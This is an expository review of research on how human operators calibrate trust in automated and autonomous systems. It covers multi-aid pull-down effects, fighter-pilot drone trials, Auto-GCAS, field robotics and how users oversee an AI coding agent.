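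In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice (2009) had 36 people steer a simulated unmanned aircraft and monitor two gauges for faults. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and the two aids differed in reliability. Participants appeared to combine their experience of both aids into one estimate of the whole system's reliability, rather than judging each aid separately.

Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, describe the limits of this experiment and the studies that followed. The participants all came from one university, and with only two gauges, a faulty aid made up half of the system. In 2010 Rice and Geels used four gauges with one imperfect aid, and trust still fell in the other three. Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark used eight gauges in 2013. One aid was either perfect or right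 only 70 per cent of the time, and its errors still lowered trust in the other seven. False alarms, where the aid reported a fault that wasn't there, had a stronger effect than misses, possibly because people noticed them more.

The result with eight gauges is surprising if people only average their experience. Suppose an operator starts with trust of 0.90 in every aid (a = 9 and b = 1 in Guo and Yang's formula). Each aid then makes 20 decisions. One aid makes six mistakes and the others make none. The table shows her final trust in one of the faultless aids if she judges each aid separately, and if she treats them all as one system.

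| Number of aids, including the faulty one | Judged separately | Judged as one system, failures count once | Judged as one system, failures count three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

If operators give each error the same weight as each correct decision, the pull-down effect almost disappears with eight aids, because there are 154 correct decisions and only six errors. A detectable effect therefore suggests that people gave the errors extra weight, as Guo and Yang's participants generally did with their drones. Averaging across aids would also raise trust in the faulty one. With two aids, the operator's trust in it would be 0.86, rather than the 0.77 justified by its own record. A pull-down effect can therefore lead to misuse of the bad aid as well as disuse of the good ones.

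A loss of trust also seems to spread between devices that people only read about. Rice and colleagues asked 94 Americans to imagine a flight, and told some of them that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake. Those participants reported less trust across five automated devices, including the autopilot, the landing gear and the video screen in the seat. A second survey of 120 people gave a similar result for a rental car with a faulty fuel warning light. The main tests average the failed device with the other four, so they exaggerate how far the loss of trust spread.

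Of about a dozen personal characteristics, only how negatively people said they felt when automation fails predicted how much trust they lost in the devices that hadn't failed. It accounted for 21 per cent of the variation in the first survey and 18 per cent in the second. But participants answered that question after reading the scenario and rating the devices, so people who had just given low ratings may have described themselves as more negative to match.

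It can be reasonable to let one device's failure count against others, though researchers often treat this pull-down effect as a bias. A passenger who sees the oxygen masks fall for no reason has some reason to doubt the airline's maintenance. If four aircraft run the same classifier and one mistakes a farmer's truck for an enemy vehicle, the other three would probably make the same mistake, and an operator who kept full trust in them would be trusting them too much. But if the cause was dust on one camera, she should keep trusting the others. To judge whether a loss of trust is excessive, researchers have to know, and tell participants, whether the agents' errors are likely to have a common cause.

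### The pull-down effect among fighter pilots

Students who monitor gauges have little experience of telling one faulty instrument from another, so Lyons, Mator and colleagues studied whether the effect also occurs among people who do such work for a living (*Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?*, 2024). Dolan describes the experiment in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (2024). Thirteen current and retired fighter pilots flew a realistic cockpit simulator alongside four autonomous aircraft. Each pilot flew six missions, four in which one of the autonomous aircraft made an error and two in which none did.

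Mator and Piper's design slides, in *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, describe how the faulty aircraft lagged behind the formation and then corrected itself. Pilots had 20 seconds to report the problem, after which a controller told them about it over the headset. At the end of the mission, they chose one of the four aircraft to strike an important ground target. They also rated their trust in the aircraft and how mentally demanding each one had been.

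An unreliable aircraft didn't significantly lower the pilots' trust in the reliable ones, but it required significantly more mental effort than they did. Pilots also reported less effort with aircraft they trusted more. In some missions all four aircraft were the same type, named "Snake" or "Lion", and in others there were two of each. Mixing the types made no clear difference, although the researchers had thought it might help pilots judge the aircraft separately. Lyons told Dolan that the missions may not have given pilots enough reason to care about the types.

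The main weakness is the small sample of 13 pilots. In the simplest analysis, researchers subtract each pilot's average trust in reliable aircraft when another aircraft failed from the pilot's trust when none failed, then test whether the average difference is above zero. With 13 pilots, this test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect about 0.85 times the standard deviation of those differences. If that standard deviation were one point on the seven-point scale, the pull-down effect would have to be about 0.85 points to give the test that chance. For an effect of half a point, the chance of a significant result would be a little over one in three.

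The effect could easily be smaller than that. In the table above, judging four aids as one system lowers trust in a faultless aid from 0.97 to 0.92 when failures count once, which corresponds to about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. The pilots also saw only one brief error in a mission, whereas the faulty aid in the table makes six. A test that used all 24 observations from each pilot might be more sensitive than the simple one, but it would still depend on the same 13 people. The slides show that the researchers had planned for 16 pilots, which would have helped only slightly. Lyons described the experiment to Dolan as one small study that needs replication.

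Dolan attributes the result to the pilots' experience. This is plausible but untested, since no novices flew the same missions. The task also made it unusually easy to identify the aircraft at fault, because pilots could see it lagging and the controller told any who missed it. The aircraft then recovered by itself and did no harm. If one had fired on a friendly convoy, even experienced pilots might well have lost trust in all four.

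The choice of aircraft for the strike also can't show whether one aircraft's lag lowered trust in the others. A pilot who avoids the aircraft that lagged shows that she trusts it less than the other three. She may have lost some trust in those too, but she still has to choose one of them. If pilots could carry out the strike themselves, their choices would show more about how much they trusted the reliable aircraft.

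Evidence from teams with several people is just as ambiguous. In the combat-vehicle simulation built in Minecraft, trust in the vehicles fell most clearly among operators whose own vehicle still worked but had to rescue a broken one. This could be a pull-down effect, or the operators could have been annoyed that their vehicle had left its task. Nobody has yet run the matching test with people in these simulations, by having one of four human analysts mislabel a target and asking the operator to rate the other three. If trust in the other analysts fell as much as trust in the other aircraft, the pull-down effect would be a general habit of judging groups rather than a reaction to machines.

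### How trust spreads through a team

An operator can also lose trust in an aircraft because a colleague has had trouble with it. *TIP* (2023), short for "Trust Inference and Propagation", presents a mathematical model of trust in teams with several people and several robots. The model separates a person's direct experience of working with a robot from indirect experience, which comes from other people. Earlier models of trust between one person and one robot include only direct experience.

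Guo and Yang's formula can illustrate the idea, although *TIP* has its own equations. Suppose an operator has never worked with a particular aircraft and starts with trust of 0.70 (a = 7, b = 3). A colleague tells her that it labelled 18 of 20 targets correctly. How much her trust in the aircraft rises depends partly on how much she trusts him. If she gives his experience as much weight as her own, her trust rises to 25/30, or 0.83. If she gives it half the weight, her trust rises to 16/20, or 0.80. If she thinks he is careless and gives it a tenth of the weight, her trust rises to 0.73.

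Reports from colleagues can also distort an operator's judgement. If she and a colleague both saw an aircraft make the same mistake, and he later tells her about it, she may count one error as two. A bad reputation could therefore spread through a squadron faster than the aircraft's record justifies. It could also last longer, because an operator who avoids the aircraft gains no direct experience that might correct it.

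*TIP* compares the full model with a version that uses only direct experience. This tests whether the additional information improves predictions, but better predictions wouldn't prove that trust had passed from one person to another. Two people who work with the same robots see many of the same successes and failures, so their trust can rise and fall together even if they never speak. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving some operators a false report about an aircraft they haven't used yet.

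The same experiment could compare human and machine sources. Half of the operators would hear from a colleague that an aircraft had mislabelled two targets, and the other half would receive the same report from another aircraft. Any difference between the two groups' trust in the reported aircraft would show how much more weight operators give to one source than the other when it describes a third agent. None of the multi-vehicle experiments has measured this.

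## Experiments on matching trust to an agent's reliability

An operator who hears from a colleague that an aircraft mislabels targets still has to decide how much to rely on it. To calibrate her trust, she could learn how often the aircraft is wrong and which kinds of label it tends to get wrong. She could then weigh the effort of checking a label against the harm of missing an error, and revise her view as she finds out which labels were right. Operators can make mistakes at each step, and researchers have tried to help them with feedback, explanations, displays of uncertainty and systems that direct their attention.

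### Learning how often and where an agent fails

One mission is too short for an operator to learn an aircraft's error rate. If an aircraft gets 2 of 24 labels wrong, its long-run error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 27 per cent (a 95 per cent confidence interval). According to Abbass and colleagues, Muir recommended giving operators explicit data on the automation's competence, training in how it works, and plenty of chances to use it.

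People don't always use such data, however. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes an experiment in which students looked at about 200 photographs of terrain, each for three quarters of a second, and decided whether a soldier was hidden there. An automated aid gave its verdict before they answered. The researchers told students that the aid was right 60, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on their group. At every level of reliability, students were more likely to err by following a wrong verdict than by ignoring a correct one, with average error scores of 0.27 and 0.13. Dzindolet and colleagues concluded that the aid's reliability didn't affect this tendency, but they noted that students had heard the figure only early on. Reminders throughout the task might have worked better.

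Finding out where errors cluster is even harder. If both wrong labels came from photographs taken through dust, the cause may be the dust, the camera angle or chance, and the operator can't tell which from two errors. She would need many more missions, or some sign from the aircraft that a particular label is doubtful.

### When a check is worth its cost

An illustrative example shows how an operator could decide whether to check. Suppose an aircraft mislabels 2 of 24 targets, and a check catches 90 per cent of errors. Checking all 24 labels then catches 1.8 errors on average, so each error caught takes about 13 checks:

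checks per error caught = 1 / (error rate × share of errors a check catches) = 1 / (0.0833 × 0.9) = 13.3

Checking every label is therefore worthwhile only if a missed error does more than about 13 times as much harm as a check. The harm from a check includes whatever the operator misses on her other cameras while she looks at the photograph. She may do best to accept every label if a wrong one only adds a few minutes to the convoy's journey, but she should check them all if a wrong one could lead the convoy into an ambush. The right amount of reliance depends on the stakes as well as the aircraft's reliability, so two operators who trust the aircraft equally can both be right to behave quite differently.

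The net benefit of checking changes when the operator knows where errors cluster. Suppose 18 of the labels come from clear photographs and are wrong 1 per cent of the time, while the other six come from dusty ones and are wrong 30 per cent of the time. The total is still about two errors in 24. The table gives the average net benefit of checking, measured in checks, for three levels of harm from a missed error.

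| What the operator checks | Errors caught | Net benefit if an error costs 5 checks | If it costs 20 checks | If it costs 200 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The six dusty photographs | 1.62 | 2 | 26 | 318 |
| All 24 photographs | 1.78 | −15 | 12 | 332 |

Checking only the dusty photographs is best when the stakes are low or moderate, because it catches most of the errors with a quarter of the effort. Checking the clear photographs too is worthwhile only when an error would be extremely serious.

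The calculation would be the same for a human analyst with the same error rate. An operator could still have good reason to check the two sources differently. For example, she might be able to check the analyst's work faster by asking him a question instead of opening the photograph.

An operator who knows the error rate can still choose badly. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce, 2002) distinguishes between operators who don't realise they have a choice between automated and manual control, those who misjudge how well each would work, and those who knowingly choose the worse option. Better information about the aircraft helps with misjudgement, but it won't necessarily change the mind of someone who prefers to do the job herself.

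### Revising trust after feedback

An operator usually sees only some of the outcomes that go into Guo and Yang's formula. If she checks only the dusty photographs in the example, she will find errors in about 27 per cent of the labels, although the aircraft mislabels only 8 per cent of all photographs. She may then trust it too little on clear photographs. If she never checks, she learns nothing about its errors until one causes harm. Checking a few labels at random would give her a fairer sample, though some of those checks would seem pointless at the time.

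Complete feedback doesn't always lead people to rely on a more accurate aid either. In another set of experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues, students looked for the hidden soldier and gave their own answer before seeing the aid's. At the end, some students learned how many errors they and the aid had made. The students then chose whether to be paid for their own decisions or the aid's, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct decision in ten randomly chosen trials. Even among those who learned that the aid had done far better, 81 per cent chose their own. In one of the experiments, 23 per cent of participants said they did so because they trusted the aid less than themselves.

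But a student who was right 80 per cent of the time would lose only 50 cents on average by refusing an aid that was right 90 per cent of the time. Some students may have thought it worth that much to rely on themselves. An operator who expects an ambush if she is wrong might choose differently.

Continuous feedback had a much stronger effect. In experiments by Dzindolet's group that Abbass and colleagues summarise, participants saw a running comparison of their own performance with that of a better aid. They stopped underusing the aid, even when they never saw its individual decisions. Hiding those decisions may have helped, because participants couldn't see the aid make an obvious mistake and lose faith in it. But a running score only helps an operator learn the aid's error rate. She can't learn from it where the errors cluster, so she still doesn't know which labels to doubt.

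In Shaw's (2022) *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, 161 students supervised four simulated aircraft that labelled vehicles as enemy or friendly. For some students all four aircraft were always right, while for others one was right only 70 per cent of the time. Students could look at a photograph for up to 2.5 seconds before deciding, or accept the label without looking. In half of the conditions, students learned each aircraft's accuracy beforehand and received feedback after every response.

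Without this information, students who had a faulty aircraft trusted and checked all four about equally. With it, their trust matched each aircraft's actual reliability more closely, but they identified targets only slightly more accurately. Perhaps 2.5 seconds with a photograph was too short to catch many of the errors. An operator who knows which aircraft to doubt may still gain little if her checks are poor. Shaw gave students the stated accuracy and the feedback together, so the experiment can't show which of them brought trust closer to actual reliability.

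These feedback experiments compared machines with the participants themselves or with other machines, so they can't show whether people would also have rejected a better human colleague, or whether a running score would have made them more willing to rely on that colleague.

### Access to the agent's reasoning

An agent that explains its decisions could help an operator recognise the wrong ones without a separate check. Wright, Chen and colleagues tested this in two experiments for the US Army (*Agent Reasoning Transparency*, 2017). Participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles with a software agent called RoboLeader, which suggested a detour whenever the convoy approached a possible hazard. They also read messages from a commander about whether each hazard was real, answered questions and watched for threats on camera.

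In the first experiment, 60 people, with an average age of 21, each completed three missions of about half an hour. Across the missions, RoboLeader made 18 suggestions, six of them wrong. One group of 20 saw only the suggestion, and another also saw the reason for it. The third saw the suggestion, the reason and how many hours ago RoboLeader had received the information behind it. A reason made a suggestion easier to compare with the commander's messages. For example, a participant could reject a detour around fog if the commander had reported that the fog had cleared.

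| RoboLeader's message | Correct suggestions accepted, out of 12 | Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 | Trust, on a scale from 12 to 84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 11.15 | 3.25 | 58.6 |
| Suggestion and reason | 10.90 | 1.14 | 54.4 |
| Suggestion, reason and age of the information | 11.25 | 2.65 | 61.6 |

Participants accepted about two thirds fewer wrong suggestions when they saw reasons, with no reliable change in how many correct ones they accepted. The reasons therefore made them more selective, not just more suspicious. Participants who also saw the age of the information accepted more than twice as many wrong suggestions as those who saw only the reason (p = .016).

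Wright and colleagues treat accepting a wrong suggestion as a sign of complacency, the same explanation that Rebensky and colleagues offered for uncorrected labels under veto. They argue that the age of the information created ambiguity, which encouraged complacency. A four-hour-old report may still be accurate, and participants couldn't tell how likely it was to be out of date. Wright and colleagues also suggest that the extra detail began to overwhelm participants. The evidence for that is weaker, because neither the workload questionnaire nor the eye-tracking data differed reliably between the groups. No group received extra information that was unambiguous, so the experiment can't separate the effects of ambiguity and extra detail.

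The group that made the fewest mistakes trusted RoboLeader least, although the difference was statistically significant only in comparison with the group that saw the age of the information (p = .029). RoboLeader was wrong a third of the time, so lower trust may have matched its reliability better. A designer who chose the messages that produced the most trust would have picked the version with the age of the information, and operators would have accepted more wrong suggestions.

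Some of this apparent complacency may have been reasonable. Participants were told in the instructions that the alternative route was at least as safe as the original, so those who believed this had little reason to worry about a needless detour. Participants also had time to think, because the simulation paused while they decided. They may have accepted wrong suggestions more because the mistake would do little harm than because checking took effort.

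In the second experiment, participants received information about hazards on both the original route and the suggested one. Access to RoboLeader's reasoning had little effect on complacency. Ambiguous information again seemed to encourage complacency, since participants who received it performed worse and decided faster. Differences between individuals mattered more than in the first experiment. Participants who could compare the two routes themselves may have needed the agent's reasons less. If so, explanations are most useful to operators who have little information of their own.

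Neither experiment had a human route planner, so it is unknown whether a human planner's reasons would help operators catch the planner's mistakes equally well. Candrian and Scherer found that transparency increased delegation only to people, but they measured how often participants delegated, not whether they could tell good decisions from bad.

### Displays of uncertainty

An agent can also show how certain it is of each decision. An overall reliability of 92 per cent gives the operator no reason to check one label before another. If the aircraft in the earlier example marked its dusty photographs as "70 per cent certain" and its clear ones as "99 per cent certain", she would know to check the dusty ones first. McGuirl and Sarter reported in 2006 that trust was better calibrated when a decision aid displayed its changing confidence than when it gave only its overall reliability.

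This works only if the agent's certainty estimates are accurate. A classifier that reports 99 per cent certainty for labels it gets wrong a third of the time would draw the operator's attention away from the errors she most needs to find. She would then have to calibrate her trust in the certainty display as well as in the labels.

Operators must also give the estimates the right weight. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* proposes a way to measure this. Participants performed a detection task with and without an aid that gave a yes-or-no judgement and an estimate of its certainty on each trial. The researchers compared the results with mathematical models of combining two sources of information, which ranged from perfectly efficient to highly inefficient. A perfectly efficient operator would defer to the aid when its certainty was much higher than her own, and keep to her own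 answer when the aid's judgement was little better than a guess.

The benchmark matters because an operator can perform better with an aid and still gain much less than the aid makes possible. *Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment with 127 people, tested whether they would use a diagnostic aid less efficiently when it was more reliable or when their own task was harder, both of which make the aid more useful. It found that people used aids less efficiently as the aids became more useful. So when an engineer improves a classifier, the operator's decisions probably won't improve as much as they could.

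These experiments used only automated aids, but a human analyst can also say that he is 70 per cent certain. Operators might take the analyst's figure as modesty and an aircraft's as a measurement, or they might treat the two alike.

### Trust after repeated failures

When an agent that has worked well begins to fail, a well-calibrated operator should lower her trust. In *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness*, Centeio Jorge, Bouman and colleagues (2023) studied how far trust falls and whether people also become less helpful to the agent. In a computer game, 54 people worked with a virtual robot to move boxes out of a house. Either partner could carry a light box alone, but heavy boxes needed both. Everyone played one game with a reliable robot. In a second game, the robot continued to work well for half of the participants. For the others, the researchers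 programmed it to break eight boxes, put four in the wrong place and collect three out of order.

Among those who saw the failures, average trust fell from 4.15 to 1.44 on a five-point scale. It barely changed in the other group, from 4.15 to 4.02. Participants with the failing robot also became slower to respond when it called for help, from an average of 15 seconds to 30, while the other group became faster. Response times varied greatly between people, and the effect was small by the researchers' measure.

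A rating of 1.44 is close to the lowest possible, but it may be justified, since the robot was meant to make 15 mistakes in a game with 25 boxes to deliver. Participants still called for its help 4.9 times on average in the second game, compared with 7.0 in the first, and this decline didn't differ reliably from the change in the other group. Some boxes needed two carriers, so participants had to rely on the robot even though they hardly trusted it.

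Centeio Jorge and colleagues acknowledge that participants who seemed unwilling to help may have been acting efficiently. A participant who expects the robot to drop the next box can score more by delivering light ones alone. The experiment also ended while the robot was still failing, so it can't show whether trust would have recovered once the robot worked again. Recovery is an essential part of calibration, since an operator who never regains trust in a repaired aircraft will underuse it.

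No participant had a human partner, so the steep fall in trust doesn't show that people punish machines more than they punish other people. Other researchers, including Alarcon and colleagues in a small investment-game study, have compared matched failures by a person and a machine, but not in the box-moving game.

### Directing pilots' attention

Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tested a system meant to help pilots divide their attention between monitoring the autonomy and their other work. Participants carried out combat tasks that didn't involve flying, during live air combat manoeuvres in which an autonomous agent appeared to control the aircraft, though its control was simulated. The researchers recorded participants' gaze, head movements, workload, performance and trust, with and without the attention system.

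With the system, performance and trust rose and workload fell. If it reduced unnecessary monitoring, it would have reduced the effort of supervision in the same way as checking only the dusty photographs. The experiment compared two versions of a cockpit with an autonomous agent, so it can't show whether pilots would have watched a human at the controls less closely, or whether the same prompts would have helped them supervise a human.

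The rise in trust is an improvement only if pilots had trusted the agent too little before. To find out, researchers need to vary how often the agent fails and see whether the attention system raises trust in a reliable agent and lowers it in an unreliable one.

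## Field trials and systems in service

Smith and Schnell's participants took part in real air combat manoeuvres, but the autonomous agent only appeared to control the aircraft. Other researchers have studied machines that actually take the controls, search a disaster site or change a company's software. Their operators often have years of training and use the same system for months. They can also suffer real harm, unlike the 13 fighter pilots who flew a simulator alongside four autonomous aircraft. For example, ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a presentation that the US Air Force cleared for release in 2017, uses a Black Hawk helicopter accident to examine why crews are reluctant to use automation.

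Field researchers lose much of the control they would have in a laboratory. In a simulator, researchers can make an aircraft mislabel exactly two targets in 24 for one group of operators and have a human analyst make the same mistakes for another, but they can't make a real fighter fail near the ground to see how the pilot reacts. Field studies also rarely have a comparison group, so when operators' trust changes, the cause could be the system's record, a software update or the operators' own growing skill.

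### A system that takes the controls from the pilot

Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented or have lost consciousness in a hard manoeuvre. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control of an F-16 fighter just before such a crash. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with the terrain and, according to Edwards Air Force Base, where test pilots evaluated it, acts the instant the path touches the terrain. It rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity until the aircraft is clear, then returns control to the pilot. It doesn't wait for consent, which an unconscious pilot couldn't give, but pilots can switch it off.

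Systems before Auto-GCAS only warned the pilot. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, explain that warnings are prone to false alarms and don't help a pilot who has lost consciousness. Pilots still resisted Auto-GCAS fiercely, according to ASASI. The designers of Auto-GCAS ranked three principles in order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Ranking collision avoidance last can still help prevent crashes, because a system that interferes with missions is no use if pilots switch it off.

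Test pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort, to establish how late the system had to act. They also rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. Engineers then calculated the time between the pilots' pull-up and the last moment at which the hardest possible recovery would still clear the ground, which they call the "nuisance budget". If it is 1.5 seconds, for example, the system can act at any point in that time without seeming premature.

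A hypothetical example shows how false alarms can lower trust in a system that prevents almost every crash. Suppose an F-16 is about to hit the ground once in every 100,000 flying hours, and a system prevents 98 per cent of these crashes but also takes over needlessly once in every 1,000 hours. Pilots would then experience about 100 needless recoveries for each useful one. A pilot with 2,000 hours would probably have had about two needless recoveries and no useful ones. In Guo and Yang's formula, if trust starts at 0.70 (a = 7, b = 3) and each failure has a weight of 1, two needless recoveries lower it to 0.58.

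Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 experimental test pilots, who said they trusted Auto-GCAS mainly because it gave no false alarms. They also trusted it because of its performance in tests and because two arrows on the head-up display move together as the system prepares to act. Pilots also liked the recovery manoeuvre because it matched their own training. This resembles a result from the In the Moment pilot study, in which people trusted a decision-maker more when it made the choice they would have made.

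The arrows could also encourage overtrust. A pilot who can see how close the system is to acting might use the arrows to fly lower than before, and one who believes Auto-GCAS will always save her might fly more aggressively in combat. Lyons and colleagues raise both possibilities but don't report that any pilot did either. Their interviews may also give too favourable a picture, because several of the researchers worked for the Air Force Research Laboratory or NASA's Armstrong centre, which had helped to develop the system. Test pilots had also watched it work repeatedly, unlike most pilots who would later use it.

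Researchers then looked at pilots in ordinary squadrons. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, used semi-structured interviews to study how operational F-16 pilots' trust developed during the first year of a longer project. *Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model* analyses a survey of 142 operational pilots, taken shortly after the system entered service, and relates their use of it to how useful and easy to use they found it. Use is an ambiguous sign of trust here, because a pilot who distrusts the system may still leave it on. Pilots at one squadron told Edwards AFB that their checklist requires them to make sure it is on.

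Most operational pilots will never need a rescue, so much of what they know about the system's successes comes from other people. Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* mentions the first credited save, of an F-16 over Syria. ASASI counted four confirmed saves by 2017, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, a page from one of the system's developers, later claimed 12, involving 13 pilots. If the pilot in the example gave each reported save as much weight as her own experience, she would need to hear of about five to regain her original level of trust. The count of saves doesn't measure reliability, because it leaves out needless recoveries and any crashes the system failed to prevent.

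Engineers compared the system's timing with when pilots themselves chose to pull up, and then designed it to act later than the pilots did. When the pilot is unconscious, there is no human decision to compare with the machine's. This evidence does not show whether pilots would have accepted the same intervention more readily from a human co-pilot.

### An aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot

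Auto-GCAS controls an aircraft for a few seconds, whereas software from the Canadian company Ribbit can fly a whole trip. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) examines trust during tests of this software in a two-seat aeroplane between 2021 and 2023. The tests produced more than 200 hours of data from taxiing, take-off, cruising and landing. A safety pilot, on board or at a ground station, could take over at any time. Five of the seven authors worked for Ribbit, so the company was partly assessing its own product.

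Two test pilots and three engineers reviewed cockpit videos and flight data after the campaign and estimated how much they had trusted the software at each moment, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also estimated a threshold, the level of trust they had needed to let it continue. In this model, a pilot takes over when the threshold rises above her trust. She can therefore take over because the situation has become more demanding, even if she trusts the software as much as before.

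The threshold was lowest during taxiing and highest during landing. During take-off, pilots held a hand over the switch that disengaged the software, and any sudden downward pitch just after lift-off made them trust the software less, even if the movement was objectively safe. Trust rose slowly during the cruise, when the software always kept to the flight path more precisely than the test pilot and gave a smoother ride. Pilots sometimes took over during taxiing out of impatience, because the software accelerated and braked too gently for them. A log would not distinguish these interventions from ones prompted by fear.

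One exception came from flights in which the aircraft rocked back and forth so that engineers could measure its stability. Pilots accepted larger and faster movements when they were flying than when the software was, although they knew the software had finer control. Wang and colleagues suggest that the physical stress and the pilots' sense of control affected their trust. The pilots may have disliked giving up control to anyone, human or software, as a car passenger may feel uneasy when the driver takes corners quickly. Researchers could test this by having a second test pilot perform the same movements.

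These trust curves are weak evidence for the threshold model. Participants based their estimates partly on the pilots' body language and on when the pilots had disengaged the software, so it is unsurprising that the curves cross where a pilot took over. Ratings given during the flights, before anyone knew when the pilot would intervene, would be a fairer test.

### Search missions with and without human direction

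Researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, compared the same robots with and without human direction in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022). The robots searched for objects such as ropes, helmets and a mannequin representing a survivor. The researchers reanalysed four one-hour missions in caves, then ran 12 half-hour missions on outdoor courses with three or four robots each. The design came from a DARPA robotics competition.

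Two expert operators, each with about 100 earlier missions, took turns running missions on three courses, with both missions in each pair on the same course. In the first, the operator could steer the robots, set their destinations or tell them which areas to search first. In the second, "autonomous" mission, the robots chose where to go, but the operator still confirmed the objects they found because the robots' detectors produced many false alarms.

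Each course contained 16 objects. The mission records give these results:

| Pair of missions | Found when the operator could direct the robots | Found when the robots chose where to go |
|---|---|---|
| Course 1, first operator | 15 | 15 |
| Course 1, second operator | 16 | 13 |
| Course 2, first operator | 14 | 7 |
| Course 2, second operator | 14 | 14 |
| Course 3, first operator | 15 | 14 |
| Course 3, second operator | 16 | 16 |
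| Total | 90 | 79 |

Robinson and colleagues give the second total as 81, apparently because they include two objects that the operator confirmed after the half hour had ended. With either total, most of the gap comes from a single pair of missions on the second course. The robots found seven fewer objects there without human direction, after an obstacle narrowed a passage and they failed to search the area beyond it. Direction made little or no difference in most of the other pairs. The robots needed a lot of help in one particular place, which an operator who looked only at the totals might mistake for a general need for some help.

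After watching the robots work alone, the operators said they trusted them more and expected to intervene less. One described the lesson as "just leave them be, unless there's a clear-cut reason why you should intervene". He also recalled an earlier cave mission in which operators who lacked confidence in the robots took over and caused them to roll over, damaging their hardware. Another time, an operator said a bad mood had made him want to intervene more often. His mood was a situational influence in Hoff and Bashir's sense, since it was unrelated to the robots' reliability.

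The claim that operators came to intervene less is based on these interviews, not on a measured decline. Each operator directed the robots in only three of the 12 missions, on a different course each time, so a trend would be hard to detect. The baseline is also unclear, because operators steered the robots by hand for an average of about two minutes per mission, which the article gives as 7.6 per cent of the time in one place and 1.25 per cent in another. Operators influenced the robots indirectly for much longer, since the robots were carrying out tasks or priorities set by the operator 70 per cent of the time. A count of manual takeovers would miss most of this influence.

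Intervening less would reflect well-calibrated trust only where the robots can manage alone. One operator said he would watch the robots in narrow gaps and otherwise try not to intervene. His trust was specific in Lee and See's sense, because it depended on the terrain.

This trial compared the operator's direction of the robots with the robots' own choices under similar conditions. But the directed mission always came first, so operators already knew the course when the robots searched it alone. They reviewed the robots' discoveries after 68 seconds on average in the second mission, compared with 103 in the first, which may be partly because they knew the course, though they also had less to do. Nobody compared the operators' trust in the robots with their trust in each other. An operator who watched a colleague direct the robots on the same course might have been just as impatient to take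 over.

### Live fire with robotic combat vehicles

In a 2020 trial at Fort Carson, Colorado, soldiers used weapons on robotic vehicles that were still at an early stage of development, unlike the robots in Australia, which had been developed for years. Brewer, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, studied four crews, each with an operator and a gunner who controlled an armed robotic vehicle from inside a crewed one. The crews trained in simulation and then with the real vehicles before firing live ammunition.

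Each crew completed seven engagements, each worth up to 100 points, with 70 needed to qualify. Three crews scored a total of 600 or more, while the least experienced crew scored 299. Together the crews qualified in 23 of 28 engagements. If performance is a sign of trust, one would expect the crews to have thought well of their vehicles.

The soldiers' ratings of the vehicle were very low, however. On a scale from 1 to 7, operators gave its trustworthiness an average of 1.57 and gunners gave it 3.50. They rated statements about its autonomous capabilities at 1.43 and 2.00, respectively. Operators rated their trust in the cameras and other awareness systems at 26 out of 100, about half the gunners' rating. Soldiers could still score well and meet the Army's standard without trusting the automation, because they did many of the tasks by hand and were slow to use the new technology.

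The soldiers' caution was probably at least partly justified, even though it may look like disuse, because the vehicles had technical faults and safety rules limited their speed in autonomous mode. Without data on how often the autonomous functions failed, it's impossible to tell whether a rating of 1.57 was too low. The averages also come from a handful of people in each role, and individual ratings varied widely.

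Gunners distrusted the vehicle's ability to drive itself, although they never used that feature. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the operators may have influenced them, a kind of indirect experience that *TIP* describes. But gunners also sat beside soldiers who kept driving the vehicle by hand, and could have drawn their own conclusions from that.

The trial had no group in ordinary crewed vehicles, so it didn't directly compare the machine's decisions with anyone's. The qualifying scores came from the Army's standards for crewed vehicles, but those cover a crew's overall shooting, not whether a person or a machine made a particular decision. To compare trust, the researchers could have asked gunners to rate a human driver and the autonomous driving system on the same terrain, after similar numbers of mistakes.

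### Users of AI software agents

Records of AI software agents now cover millions of interactions, far more than any military trial. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. When Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default. Users could instead approve every action automatically and interrupt the agent if they saw something they didn't like.

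People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without approval in about 20 per cent of their sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for people with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Both figures can rise together because users who have turned approvals off have to interrupt the agent to stop it, whereas users who approve every action can refuse one. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to monitoring the work as a whole.

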